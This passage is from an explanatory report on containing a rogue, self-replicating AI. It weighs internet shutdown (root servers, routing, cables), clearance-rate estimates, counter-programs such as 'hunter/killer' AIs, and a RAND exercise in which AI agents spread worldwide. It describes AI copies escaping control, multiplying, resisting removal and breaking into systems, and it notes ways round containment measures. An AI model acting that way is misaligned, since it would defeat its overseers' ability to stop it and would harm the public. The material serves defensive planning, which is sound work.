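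Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very hard. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even if all 12 cooperated, many lookups would keep working for about a day because other computers store recent answers, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Another method is to make the largest networks stop announcing routes for data, but most of them are probably based outside the United States. Physically disconnecting everything is unrealistic because the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links.

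Vermeer points out that a shutdown would contain a rogue AI without eradicating it, and that people would have to coordinate the eradication without the internet. In the earlier example, if a shutdown stopped 1,000 copies from multiplying and defenders still removed them at a rate of 0.5 a day, clearance would take 14 days instead of 26. If losing the internet halved the removal rate, clearance would take 28 days, slightly longer than with no shutdown. A shutdown makes more sense against a population that doubles every day, because defenders could not otherwise shrink it at a removal rate of 0.5 a day.

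The remaining option is to release other programs against the AI. "Digital vermin", as Vermeer calls them, would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would find rogue copies and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two options but highly speculative. A hunter would have the advantage of whole data centres to run on, but one capable enough to win might itself be hard to control. The update sent to Mozi's devices was a very simple form of this idea, and Mozi survived it.

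These measures are meant for a catastrophe, and they would do far more harm than a thousand small copies earning money to rent servers. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but notes that they would probably be better where the targets are known. Gruetzemacher scales the response to the danger, starting with closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems. Network shutdowns come later, and cutting off critical infrastructure such as electricity is for the most extreme cases.

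Officials would also have to work out what they were facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times with different participants, who played senior US national security officials. They first had to respond to a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

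The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of those responses were incompatible. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the AI because it had already spread so far. The scenario's designers chose how far it spread, so this is not evidence that a real escaped AI would spread that far. The difficulty of identifying the attacker is more realistic, since OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. If a population doubles every three days, defenders who spend a week identifying the attacker will have about five times as many copies to remove.
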